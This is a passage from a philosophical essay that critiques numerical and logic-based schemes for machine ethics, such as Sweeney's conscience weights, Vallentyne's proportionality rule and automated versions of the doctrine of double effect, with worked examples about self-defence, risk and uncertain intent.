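Vallentyne does give numbers. In a paper circulated with his *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, he sets a limit for attackers who are not culpable, such as someone about to turn on a light without knowing that the switch is wired to a bomb. The rule starts with the total harm that the attacker and the defender will suffer under each of the defender's options:

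| The defender's option | Harm to defender | Harm to attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the attacker completely | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop most of the harm | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the attacker isn't responsible for the harm, the defender may inflict no more than she would by choosing an option with the lowest total, which here means 2 units. If he is responsible for it, though still not culpable, the permitted total rises by the amount of harm he is responsible for:

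permitted total = lowest total + harm the attacker is responsible for

An attacker responsible for all 10 units raises the permitted total to 13, so the defender may now stop him completely. Vallentyne says that any harm to the attacker up to 12 units is acceptable. (By the letter of his definition, 13 would also be acceptable if it spared the defender her last unit of harm.)

This limit depends on which options are available, whereas Sweeney's is a fixed multiple of the threat. With only the first two options, the defender could inflict 10 units even on someone blown towards her by the wind. But 10 units become excessive once she can stop most of the harm by inflicting less. Sweeney's machine would also inflict the smaller harm on a distracted attacker, since it minimises the total weight. Against a deliberate attacker, it would inflict all 10 units, because they weigh at most 0.1 and leaving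 the defender with 1 unit weighs more.

Vallentyne admits that he has no compelling reason for adding exactly 100% of the harm the attacker is responsible for. He finds 100% more natural than 50% or 300%, and certainly more plausible than 10,000%. Adding 10,000% is much like applying a factor of 100, the middle of Sweeney's three suggestions. Their views don't directly conflict, because Sweeney's factor is for villains, and Vallentyne thinks the limits on harming culpable attackers are radically weaker and may not exist.

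### Do lexical levels cause jumps?

Lexical levels are attractive because they stop many trivial harms from outweighing a grave one. In his early *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, Sweeney imagined a switch that would kill one person if you flipped it and pinch everyone in the world if you didn't. At the time, he proposed leaving some of the pinches out of the calculation, because many people wouldn't want someone to die to spare them a pinch. With lexical levels, the machine can count every pinch and still leave the switch alone.

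The usual objection is that pain varies continuously but the levels are discrete. With a sharp boundary, a machine would let a million people suffer an hour of pain just below it to spare one person an hour of almost identical pain just above it. Sweeney replies that the confidences in the table can blur the boundary. An hour of pain at 5 would then have 55% of its weight at level 1 and 45% at level 0.

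I don't think this solves the problem, because any weight at level 1, however small, still outranks everything at level 0. An hour of pain at 4, with only 1% of its weight at level 1, would outrank any number of lies and thefts. The jump now occurs at the mildest pain that has any chance of belonging at level 1.

The blurred boundary also lets moderate pains add up. If an hour of pain at 6 weighs ten times as much as an hour at 4, the pain at 6 contributes 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 at level 1 and the pain at 4 contributes 0.01. The machine would be indifferent between sparing one person the worse pain and sparing 990 people the milder one. That trade may be reasonable, but it relies on the ordinary addition that the levels were supposed to prevent. Even pinches would add up if the machine assigned a one-in-a-trillion chance that a pinch is major pain. Sweeney could set that chance to zero, but that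 would bring back a sharp boundary, this time between pains with no chance of being major and pains with a tiny one.

### Killing to prevent a small risk

A villain forces someone to play Russian roulette with a hundred-barrel gun, so the victim has a 1% chance of dying. Sweeney thinks a machine may kill him as a last resort, and that the same is true for any risk above about 0.1%. Above this threshold the villain's right to life falls to its minimum, just as if he were certain to kill. Below it, the full weight of his right gradually returns:

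x = b × (threshold / risk − 1)

weight = full weight × arctan(x) / (π/2)

The arctangent is 0 when x is 0 and approaches π/2 as x grows, so dividing it by π/2 gives a fraction between 0 and 1. The constant b controls how quickly the weight returns, and Sweeney sets it to 0.001. He also says the weight should never fall below the minimum that applies above the threshold.

For a villain who planned the attack and has a full weight of about 90,900, this gives:

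| Risk to one victim | Weight of killing the villain | Weight of letting the victim run the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 58 | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 520 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a million | about 45,400 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in a billion | about 90,800 | 0.000000001 |

The last column rests on the assumption that a risk weighs as much as the number of deaths expected from it. On that assumption, the arctangent rule makes no difference in any of these rows. When the risk to the victim is below 1 in 1,000, allowing it weighs less than 0.001, so the machine would spare the villain even if his weight stayed at its minimum.

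The threshold also conflicts with leaving the proportionality factor open. Killing someone to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death inflicts a thousand times the expected harm it prevents. A machine with a factor of 10 could inflict at most 10 units of pain to prevent a certain harm of 1 unit, but it could kill to remove that 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Sweeney would have to explain why risks deserve a more generous limit than certain harms.

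Vallentyne also weights harms by their probability, but his rule is much less permissive. If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, as Quong has it, a 1% risk of death is an expected harm of 10 units. If the defender can remove that risk only by hurting a non-culpable person who is responsible for it, he may inflict up to 20 units, or about two broken fingers. The villain's culpability must account for much of the difference between this limit and killing.

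Sweeney mainly has in mind risks over very short periods, but Vallentyne gives no special importance to when the harm would happen. He sees no difference in principle between someone who is 90% likely to attack in two minutes and someone who is 90% likely to attack in two years. In practice, there are usually less harmful ways to stop the later attack, and his necessity condition requires the defender to use them.

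### A million people at a one-in-a-billion risk

Sweeney also applies his threshold to groups. Suppose a villain exposes a million people to a one-in-a-billion risk that they will all die together. Sweeney says this would justify killing the villain, but his formula gives that result only under some interpretations of "risk".

If the risk means the expected number of deaths, it is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.001, exactly the threshold. The villain's weight is then at its minimum of 0.001. Letting the group run the risk also weighs 0.001, so killing him is tied with sparing him, and with one more person at risk the machine would kill him. If he had acted on the spur of the moment, his minimum weight would be 0.01 and the machine would spare him.

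If "risk" means each person's own chance of dying, it is one in a billion. The villain then keeps a weight of about 90,800, and killing him is clearly unjustified. The result is the same if "risk" means the chance that at least one person dies, because either everyone dies or everyone survives.

Counting each person's risk separately also gives a bad answer in a more realistic case. Suppose someone is about to poison a city's water supply, which would give each of its million inhabitants a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. About 100 people would die, but the poisoner's weight would be about 520, so the machine would let him do it. Expected deaths are a better measure. But if the formula uses them, the arctangent rule is as redundant for groups as it was for one victim, at least when the choice is between killing the attacker and allowing the risk.

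Adding up expected deaths also helps when an attacker repeats a small risk. Ten turns at a 0.09% chance of death give a total chance of about 0.9%. A machine that considered each turn separately would never find the risk high enough to justify killing him. Sweeney avoids this problem in his roulette example by assuming that the villain is sure to stop after one pull of the trigger.

Sweeney's lexical levels cause a further difficulty with small risks. His list puts exposing someone to a minor risk of death at level 0, and puts exposing them to a major risk at level 1, along with every violation of the right to life. The list covers risks that the machine creates, but if letting someone run a minor risk also belongs at level 0, protecting people from a one-in-a-billion risk could not justify killing the villain, however many people faced it. Sweeney could reply that the group's total risk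 is what matters, but then he would have to explain why risks add up across people while pinches do not.

A plausible explanation, which Sweeney doesn't give, is that nobody suffers more than a pinch even if everyone in the world is pinched. But if a million people each run a small risk of death, somebody may die, and that person loses as much as the villain would. So someone who thinks that small harms don't add up can still add up small risks of a large harm.

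Even so, killing the villain in this case is hard to accept. If machines killed a billion such villains, they would prevent one disaster on average, killing a billion people to save a million. The ratio of villains killed to victims saved is the same as when a single victim faces a 1-in-1,000 risk, but here the victims are much less likely to be in any danger.

Sweeney himself argued in a forum comment against relying on expected values when probabilities are extremely low. Someone who could make 10²⁰ bets might sensibly accept a bet with a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of winning, he says, but nobody lives long enough to make that many. The same argument would apply to the one-in-a-billion risk here, because nobody will meet a billion villains of this kind. He could reply that one in a billion isn't low enough, but his model would then need a second threshold, below which the machine ignores a risk however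 many people share it.

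## Estimating intent and choosing the constants

A machine deciding whether to stop someone cannot see what that person knows or intends. Sweeney's blameworthiness levels depend on both, so he has the machine estimate the probability of each level and average the weights. Take a man who is equally likely to be grossly negligent, with a cap of about 3, and to have formed a bad intent on the spur of the moment, with a cap of 0.01. Killing him weighs

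0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.505

so the machine lets him kill one person but stops him from killing two. Before killing him to save a single victim, it would have to be about 67% sure that he meant harm.

That seems reasonable, but the man in the example is seriously at fault either way. More often the doubt will be whether a suspect is at fault at all. Vallentyne's man at the light switch, which someone has wired to a bomb, is a good test. If the machine can stop him only by killing him, it matters a great deal whether he wired the switch himself or just wants some light. Let p be the chance that he knows nothing. With the exposure and culpability that Sweeney usually assumes for people outside the danger, an innocent man's right to life weighs about 90,900, so

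average weight = p × 90,900 + (1 − p) × 0.001

Letting one victim die has a weight of 1, so the machine may kill him to save one person only if p is below about 1 in 91,000.

| Chance that he knows nothing | Victims needed before the machine may kill him |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 45,400 |
| 1 in 10 | about 9,090 |
| 1 in 100 | 909 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

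The second term in the average rarely matters. In practice, the machine multiplies 90,900 by the chance that the man is innocent and ignores how wicked he is if guilty, which Sweeney's upper levels describe in detail.

The same arithmetic can reverse the verdict on *Distracted Driver*. With four pedestrians on the crossing, Sweeney's machine steers the car into the barrier because their combined weight of 4 exceeds the driver's, which is capped at about 3. But the driver keeps his full weight if he had a seizure. If the chance of that is above roughly 1 in 92,000, his average weight rises above 4 and the machine lets the car hit all four pedestrians.

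Stranger still, the certainty required depends on where the suspect is standing. If the man at the switch is in the room with the bomb, he is fully exposed to the harm, and with a culpability of 0.5 his right to life has a weight of 50. The machine may then kill him if the chance that he is innocent is below 1 in 50. But being next to the bomb is some evidence that he doesn't know about it, so if anything the machine should be more careful with him.

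Nobody could check that a machine meets the stricter standard. By a common statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 91,000 takes about 270,000 test cases with no errors. Each case would need a correct answer about what somebody intended. The obvious source of such answers is the courts, which surely make mistakes more often than once in 91,000 cases.

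### Reasonable belief

The law requires much less certainty. In most American states, a person may use deadly force if she reasonably believes that someone is about to kill her. English law allows force even if her belief is unreasonable, provided she honestly holds it and the force is reasonable in the circumstances as she believes them to be. Neither specifies how likely the attack must be, but a reasonable belief can surely be wrong more than once in 91,000 times.

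Part of this leniency exists because frightened people have only seconds to decide, and that reason applies less to machines. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out that artificial agents can process more information than people, at least within a narrow field, and are not blinded by fear or panic (Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*). That is a reason to hold machines to a higher standard than a homeowner at her front door, but not to one a thousand times higher.

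A programmer could instead copy the law's general approach and let the machine act once the chance of killing an innocent person falls below a fixed threshold, such as 5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises two difficulties. The first is that any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and the second comes from a case that Smith and Jackson (2006) use in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* against moral theories with absolute prohibitions.

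Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The skiers may be murderers or may have no idea what they are about to do. Let the chance that a given skier is innocent be 4%, independently of the other. This is below the 5% threshold, so you may shoot the first skier, and by the same reasoning you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

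1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

so it seems you may not shoot both. You could reply that each shot is a separate act and needs a separate judgement. Then everything depends on how many bullets you use, because a single shot that killed both skiers would break the rule and two shots would not.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest applying the threshold to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of dying innocently, so both shots are permissible. The philosopher Michael Huemer objects that this patient-centred rule allows exposing many people to a risk just under the threshold but forbids exposing one person to a risk just over it. If a machine shot a hundred people, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, it would almost certainly kill at least one innocent person, and four on average. The rule allows this but forbids shooting one person whose chance of innocence is 6%.

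Sweeney's averaging has neither problem. His machine may shoot one skier when p × 90,900 is less than 10, and it may shoot both when 2 × p × 90,900 is less than 20, which is the same condition, so the number of bullets makes no difference. This advantage fits the conclusion of *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) that a threshold like the criminal law's "beyond reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles in the ethics of killing, while decision theory holds more promise for people who believe in rights.

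### Constraints inside decision theory

Standard decision theory has an agent choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Lazar argues that this need not be utilitarian, though many people associate the two, because a utility need only measure how strongly moral reasons support an outcome, whatever those reasons are. A rule that killing one innocent person is justified only to save a thousand can be represented by making the utility of the killing a thousand times as negative as that of a death the agent merely allows. Sweeney's conscience weights are utilities of this kind with the sign reversed.

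Absolute rules are harder to include. One method, which Sweeney's lexical levels use, ranks every breach of the rule above every other consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly fanatical, because an agent would have to minimise the chance of breaking the rule, whatever benefits it had to give up. Nobody could drive a friend to the airport, since there is always some chance of killing a pedestrian. Sweeney recognises this problem and says that his levels apply only to breaches that are a "sure thing", while people may trade mere risks of a serious breach against benefits. He has not said how certain a breach must be to count as a sure thing. Any figure he chose would be another threshold, and the skiers example would be a problem for it too.

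A second method puts a ceiling on the benefits. For example, the value of saving lives could rise towards 100 without ever passing it, while killing an innocent person counts as a harm of 1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify killing someone known to be innocent, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10% chance of doing so. If the first life saved is worth 1, the machine may kill to save a single victim when the chance that the person it kills is innocent is at most 1 in 1,000. That is about ninety times more permissive than Sweeney's model when the person's innocence is uncertain, though this method is stricter than his when the person is known to be innocent. The drawback is that once a machine has saved a great many people, saving a million more adds almost no value.

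Lazar rejects the most familiar argument for averaging, that it produces the best results in the long run, because people who believe in rights don't think good results justify whatever produces them. The argument is harder to dismiss for a machine that exists in a million copies. Each copy might face a separate case like the man at the light switch, with one potential victim and a 1% chance that the man knows nothing. Machines that always kill the man would save the million people Sweeney's machines would let die, but they would kill about 990,000 would-be murderers and 10,000 men who only wanted to turn on a light.

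Those 10,000 deaths are a terrible result for a product, but they are a hundredth of the deaths prevented. In advance, an ordinary person is a hundred times as likely to be saved by such a machine as to be killed by it by mistake. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A policy with these numbers might meet this standard if the mistakes fell evenly, but not if the machine often misread the intentions of people with, say, an unusual gait or a tremor, because they would bear most of the risk and get the same protection as everyone else.

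### Whether evidence can remove a right

All of this assumes that a man with a 1% chance of innocence keeps 1% of an innocent man's claim against being killed. Van der Vossen (2016), in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, argues instead that people lose their rights against defensive force when others have compelling evidence that they are a threat.

His main argument adapts an example by Frank Jackson, in which a doctor ought to prescribe a drug that she knows is only second best, because one of the two alternatives would cure the patient and the other would kill him, and she can't tell which is which. In van der Vossen's version, Vince is about to set off a bomb that will kill a hundred people. Annie has three ways to stop him:

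- Option A kills only Vince.
- Option B kills Vince and five innocent people.
- Option C kills Vince and ninety-five innocent people.

She knows how to carry out B. She also knows how to carry out the other two options, but she doesn't know which one is A. If what she ought to do depended only on the facts, she ought to choose A, but she could only try to do so by taking a 50% chance of killing ninety-five people. She should clearly choose B. Van der Vossen concludes from this that moral requirements depend on the agent's evidence.

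The conclusion is sound as far as Annie's choice goes, and a machine could hardly act on anything except evidence. (Sweeney's machine would also prefer B to the gamble, but it would choose neither. If the five are fully exposed to the bomb and have a culpability of 0.5, killing them weighs 250, and letting a hundred people die weighs 100.)

The step from there to rights is less secure. In the case of the murderer's innocent twin, van der Vossen reasons that the homeowner acts permissibly when she attacks him, so she doesn't wrong him. It follows, on his account, that she doesn't violate the twin's rights and that the twin is therefore liable to her attack. But someone can act permissibly and still infringe a right, as in Thomson's case of the steak. The five people whom Annie kills under option B had done nothing to lose their rights either. It seems more natural to say that she infringes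 those rights with good reason, and the same could be true in the twin's case.

On van der Vossen's account, an innocent man has no right against a guard robot that has compelling evidence against him, and presumably nobody owes his family compensation for an infringement. Van der Vossen assumes that the faulty evidence is not the defender's fault, so only a company that trained its robot well could appeal to his argument. The robot's error rate would then determine how many innocent people had no rights against it.

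He also gives an example that counts against averaging. Annie knows there is a 90% chance that Vince is liable to be killed. Suppose this is enough to justify killing him. Now she faces a hundred people and knows that exactly ninety of them are about to commit murder. Van der Vossen says she may not pick one at random and shoot, although the chance that her target is liable is again 90%.

Many people will feel that Annie needs evidence about *this* person, even if each of the ninety murderers threatens a separate victim. If so, the difference between the cases can't be explained just by the chance that shooting one murderer saves nobody, and it may require a new principle. If these people are right, the machine has a problem, because its estimate is much closer to picking from the crowd than to knowing something about Vince. A program that has learned to recognise attackers gives a 90% probability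 because about 90% of the people in its training data who looked and moved like this turned out to be attackers. Sweeney's average treats the two kinds of evidence alike, since it includes the probability of guilt but not what that probability is based on.

Averaging may also understate how bad some mistakes are. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) compares two cases in which a demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In the first, she has checked the building, and the chance that anyone is there is 0.01. In the second, she has heard a voice that might be a television, and the chance is 0.8. Lazar argues that the second killing is a worse wrong, whereas most writers would say that the killings are equally bad and that Allie is only more to blame for the second. His reason is that the riskier killing shows more disrespect for the victim and makes his safety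 depend more on luck. He holds the same view when the doubt is about whether the victim is liable.

Standard decision theory can't represent this, because the utility of an outcome can't depend on how likely it was. Sweeney could add it by letting the weight of an innocent person's life rise with p. If killing someone known to be innocent were twice as bad as killing someone almost certain to be guilty, then with 90,900 as the upper figure, the required certainty for one victim would fall from 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 45,000. To bring it down to 1 in 100, the first killing would have to be about 900 times as bad as the second. Disrespect and bad luck don't seem to explain so large a factor.

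### Two constants

The trouble lies with the number 90,900, then, more than with averaging. That number follows from two choices, which are easier to see if we rewrite the equation as

weight = A × (1 − h × c) / (1 + (A/B − 1) × h)

Here A is the number of deaths it would take to justify killing someone completely outside the danger, and B is the same number for a blameless person fully inside it. Sweeney sets A = 1,000,000 and B = 100, which gives the 9,999 in his denominator.

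Sweeney describes the model as a template that people can adapt to their own intuitions, so anyone could choose their own values for the constants A and B. He says that for now he isn't trying to find a framework everyone can agree on. Elsewhere he hopes that AI systems will trust each other more if their consciences are identical or at least open to inspection. Two robots with different constants would not have identical consciences, and a pedestrian could not know how much weight either one gave to her life.

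Choosing A and B also fixes how the weight falls between them. The weight of a blameless person is halved at an exposure of B/(A − B), which is 0.0001 with Sweeney's values. With far more moderate values, such as A = 1,000 and B = 5, it is halved at about 0.005, and somebody halfway into danger has a weight of only 10. If A is to stay far above B, no choice of the two constants can express the view that somebody halfway into danger should lose about half of their protection. The equation would need a third constant, such as a power to which h is raised.

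Sweeney set the caps for the guilty by counting how many blameless people he would let die, and by asking how large a risk to one person would justify the killing. Both methods give 0.001 and 0.01 for the top two levels. Anyone who thinks a 1% risk of death is exactly a hundredth as bad as a death will get the same answer from both, so the agreement is not independent support. The second method doesn't work for gross negligence, because the cap there is 3 and a risk can't exceed 1.

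Lazar's discussion of Allie suggests a third method, which is to infer the constants from the risks that people accept. By going ahead when the chance of killing someone was 0.8, Allie showed that she valued not killing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times her employer's profit. At 0.01, the figure is at most 100 times the profit. The same calculation works for defenders:

| How sure a defender must be to kill in order to save one person | Implied weight of killing an innocent suspect, at most |
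|---|---|
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 100,000 |

Someone who would let a police officer shoot when 99% sure is committed to a weight of about 100. But they might well refuse to kill one uninvolved stranger to save a hundred people, or even a thousand. If both judgements are right, a suspect who turns out to be innocent doesn't have the same claim as a stranger known to be innocent. Van der Vossen's theory would explain that difference, and Lazar's would to a lesser extent, but Sweeney's model gives the two the same weight.

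### What surveys can contribute

The constants are meant to capture people's consciences, so it is natural to base them on more people's judgments than Sweeney's. The usual dilemmas are of little use for this because they give only loose bounds. If the workman on the side track is fully exposed and has a culpability of 0.5, most people's approval of diverting the trolley implies that B is below 10, whereas Sweeney sets it at 100. Their refusal to push the man off the footbridge implies only that his weight in the model is above 5, with no upper limit.

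Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticize this reliance on one and five in *Beyond killing one to save five*. Researchers have often treated people's willingness to kill one to save five as showing whether they accept weighing consequences. When experimenters also vary the ratio of lives saved to lives lost and the probability of each outcome, people's answers change with both. This suggests that many people are threshold deontologists, which is encouraging for the general shape of Sweeney's model. This sort of experiment could also estimate A, provided people can give meaningful answers about ratios in the thousands, which is doubtful.

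Evidence about fault comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that the site had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors preferred to spare people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, but they cared more about sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

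The Moral Machine results support including something like Sweeney's culpability input, since a pedestrian who crosses against the light bears more responsibility for being in danger. They don't support how he includes it. In his equation, culpability matters only in proportion to exposure, and the Moral Machine didn't ask people about pedestrians whom the car could reach only with difficulty. The pictures also showed visitors who was crossing illegally, whereas a real car would have to determine whether the signal was broken.

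The visitors were also volunteers, and so not a fair sample of any country. The main problem, which would remain even with a perfect sample, is that we need moral standards from outside the survey to decide which of its results to use. The Moral Machine found a preference for sparing people of higher social status, such as executives over the homeless, and hardly anyone thinks that cars should act on it. If we discard that result because it is unjust, we are already using such standards. We could then keep the result about illegal crossing because it is fair that people bear the consequences of their own choices, but our reason for using it would be that argument rather than the survey.

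Surveys are better able to settle the more modest question of whether people would trust these machines, because that is a matter of fact. Sweeney wants people to trust them, so if most people would refuse to live near a machine that let four pedestrians die because the driver might have had a seizure, that would be strong evidence against his constants. He might not accept that evidence, though. He has corrected his "ideal" conscience to fit his views about cause, effect and personal responsibility, and he could say that the majority's consciences need the same correction.

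### Language models as judges of intent

Whatever the constants are, the probabilities also need a source. The obvious candidate is a language model, which can estimate from a description of a scene how likely it is that someone meant harm.

Some evidence suggests that large language models are unreliable at judging moral cases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In a second study, most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the question was reworded to swap the meanings of yes and no.

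The questions in the study were about what to do, but a calculator would use a model only to estimate the inputs. A model might be more consistent about whether a driver was looking at his phone than about whether to sacrifice him. The study also used older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. But even consistency that is excellent for most purposes is not enough here. If a model gives a 99.9% probability that a man planned an attack when asked "Did he intend it?", and 99% when asked "Was it an accident?", the number of victims needed to justify stopping him rises from 91 to 909.

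### Whether the calculator is redundant

A system that can judge intent, negligence and danger this well understands a great deal about people. This strengthens the forum objection that its makers could simply tell it to do what they would endorse on reflection. The commenter who raised it argued that working out what that instruction implies is the same kind of task as predicting an action's effects, which Sweeney's list already requires. The commenter also said that language models in 2024 gave a reasonable answer when asked what they would do given such a goal.

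Sweeney thinks this underrates the difficulty of working out what people deeply value, which no human has managed. But ordinary people can tell what lying and stealing are. He expects that the first very capable systems may have to defend people against other such systems before anyone has solved the harder problem. He wants a limited program to check a stronger system's plans, which would be an easier task. If a user says "make me lots of money", the program only has to detect that a plan involves theft.

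The commenter replied that many items on the list are far beyond what a limited program could check. For example, the program would have to predict a plan's effects on the whole world to tell whether the plan fails to help distant people avoid major emotional pain.

The equation for the right to life supports the commenter's point. To estimate exposure, the program has to predict what everyone nearby will do, and to estimate culpability, it needs to know how each person came to be there. Assigning a blameworthiness level also means judging what a person knew and what they could easily have found out, which isn't much like noticing a theft. In the same exchange, Sweeney said he would be alarmed if people released a powerful system based on a method that was right a little over 90% of the time. That concern applies to his own method, which goes badly wrong whenever a suspect's guilt is less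 certain than 99.999%.

His best argument is that the calculator's decisions are transparent. If it lets four people die, an engineer can open the record, see that it put the chance of a seizure at 1 in 1,000, and ask whether that estimate or the 90,900 was at fault. A system told to do what people would endorse on reflection still has to decide how much doubt is too much before killing someone, but it doesn't have to record the figure. The calculator could be valuable as a second opinion on such a system even if its constants were poor, because a large disagreement between them would be a reason to ask a human, if there was time.

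Developers have so far taken an approach closer to the commenter's. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists considerations for weighing potential harms, including how probable and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether the model would be its direct cause, and whether the person at risk has consented. It assigns them no weights and leaves the model to judge how to balance them, except that there is a short list of things the model must never do.

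The document does have its own way of averaging over intent. It suggests that the model consider everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. It says some requests are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, would use the answer to hurt people. These figures are as extreme as Sweeney's, but they are much easier to accept, because the model's caution only deprives innocent people of an answer to a question, while the person in the next room dies when Sweeney's machine is cautious about the man at the light switch.

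## Logical rules for permissible harm

Sweeney's calculator estimates what a suspect intends but doesn't account for the machine's own intentions. A robot that turns a trolley to save five people gets the same total as one that turns it to kill the workman. Many philosophers think this difference matters, and several research groups have programmed the doctrine of double effect, a rule that takes it into account.

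### The doctrine clause by clause

The doctrine covers acts that have both good and bad effects. PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, and Health Care Ethics USA credits the Jesuit Joannes Gury with stating its conditions explicitly. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, give a version with five clauses:

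1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than some set amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones.
4. The agent does not use the bad effects as a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

Clause 1 concerns the act apart from its effects, so firing a gun can satisfy it even though killing someone would not. Clause 3 rules out a robot that intends the workman's death. Clause 4 is the usual explanation of why people approve of turning the trolley but not of pushing the man off the footbridge. Clause 5 excludes people who welcome an excuse to cause the harm.

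Self-defence fits the doctrine of double effect less well than the doctrine's history suggests. According to Aquinas Online's *Double Effect*, it is doubtful that anyone firing a gun in the panic of an attack could intend only to stop the attacker. The defender can answer that she would be just as happy if the attacker survived and ran away, so his death is a side effect. But she stops him by wounding him, and a wound is a harm, so clause 4, read strictly, forbids it. Anyone who programs the doctrine has to decide which harms count as bad effects, and the verdict often depends on that choice.

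### Writing the doctrine as logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It describes facts that hold at particular times and the actions that start or end them. It also has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do.

Ordinary logic can lead to false conclusions about what people know, because it lets one name replace another whenever both refer to the same thing. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife, but not that Moe owns it. Ordinary logic would imply that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The same mistake would make Vallentyne's man at the light switch guilty of knowingly setting off the bomb, because he knows he is flipping the switch, and flipping the switch is setting off the bomb. The special operators block this substitution.

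For clause 2, a utility function gives each fact a value at each moment. The program adds these values up to a chosen time horizon and checks that

value of what the act starts − value of what the act ends > γ

where γ is the set amount. In the researchers' tests, a death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5.

For clause 4, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the workman on the side track, turning the trolley still saves the people on the main track, so his death is a side effect. Without the man on the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means.

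The researchers ran both cases with two people on the main track, using an automated prover called ShadowProver. They found that turning the trolley was permissible and that the push was not, because it failed clause 4 alone. Each step took about a second or less. They left clause 5 for later because it requires hard reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances.

Clause 3 was relatively easy to check because the researchers gave the machine the premise that it ought to save the two people, and the logic has a rule that derives an agent's intention from an obligation it recognises. Checking the clause therefore meant checking what the programmers had told the machine to do. Researchers would need another way to determine the intentions of other kinds of system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the only way to verify a complete black box would be to ask it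 what it intends and trust the answer.

### The gun that locks itself

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, proposed building this reasoning into guns. In their imagined version of a shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, the gunman's rifle locks while he is still in the car park, but the arriving police officers' guns still work. They simulated both parts of the scenario on a laptop.

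| | The gunman's rifle | A police officer's gun |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is given | What the gunman intends; a rule against stopping innocent people from ever pursuing their goals again | The rule, the doctrine of double effect, and the fact that killing the gunman will save four officers |
| What it proves | Firing is forbidden; it finds no proof that double effect overrides the ban | Double effect permits the shot |
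| What it does | Locks the rifle | Leaves the gun unlocked |
| Time taken | Under 1 second | 3 seconds |

The rule comes from a theory of why killing is wrong, namely that it cuts off every goal the victim still has. To use it, the prover needs a definition of prevention. One person prevents another from reaching a goal if he

- knows that the other person wants the goal and intends to reach it,
- knows that the other person will succeed unless he interferes,
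- knows that a certain act would block the goal, and
- performs that act.

Taken literally, the rules imply that a gunman who knows nothing about the strangers he shoots does not prevent any of them from doing anything. A programmer could add the premise that the gunman knows they all want to get home.

The override also looks circular, because killing is forbidden unless double effect permits it, and double effect permits only acts that are not forbidden. The traditional solution is to apply clause 1 to firing the gun rather than to killing, but then someone has to specify which description of the act the machine should use.

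The researchers wrote all these premises by hand, including the gunman's intentions, the rule and the number of officers at risk. Once the machine has them, the proof is relatively easy. Bringsjord and colleagues list knowledge of a person's intentions as something a real guardian system would need, but the simulations start with that knowledge.

The deletion test gives the right answer about the gunman. If he is deleted from the description, nobody is shooting at the four officers and they are safe, so his death counts as a side effect. The test checks whether the people in danger would be safe if this person had never been there, which separates attackers from people used as tools but not from people who are merely in the way. If a man has fainted in a crowd's only escape route, deleting him also saves the crowd, so blowing him up along with the rubble around him would pass clause 4.

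The result also depends on how the good effect is worded. If it is "the gunman stops shooting" instead of "the officers live", deleting him also deletes the good effect, so his death counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test becomes unintuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same objects, and call it a first attempt.

The proposal predates language models that could plausibly draft such premises from a description of a scene. Current models could try, though mistakes about intent would matter as much here as in Sweeney's model. Later work has also improved the treatment of causes. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), for example, implements a definition of actual causation in answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

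### The same case in HERA

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that tests a situation against several ethical principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. If the principles give conflicting results, a robot can hesitate or ask a person. The team installed the library in a robot called IMMANUEL, which explains its verdicts aloud.

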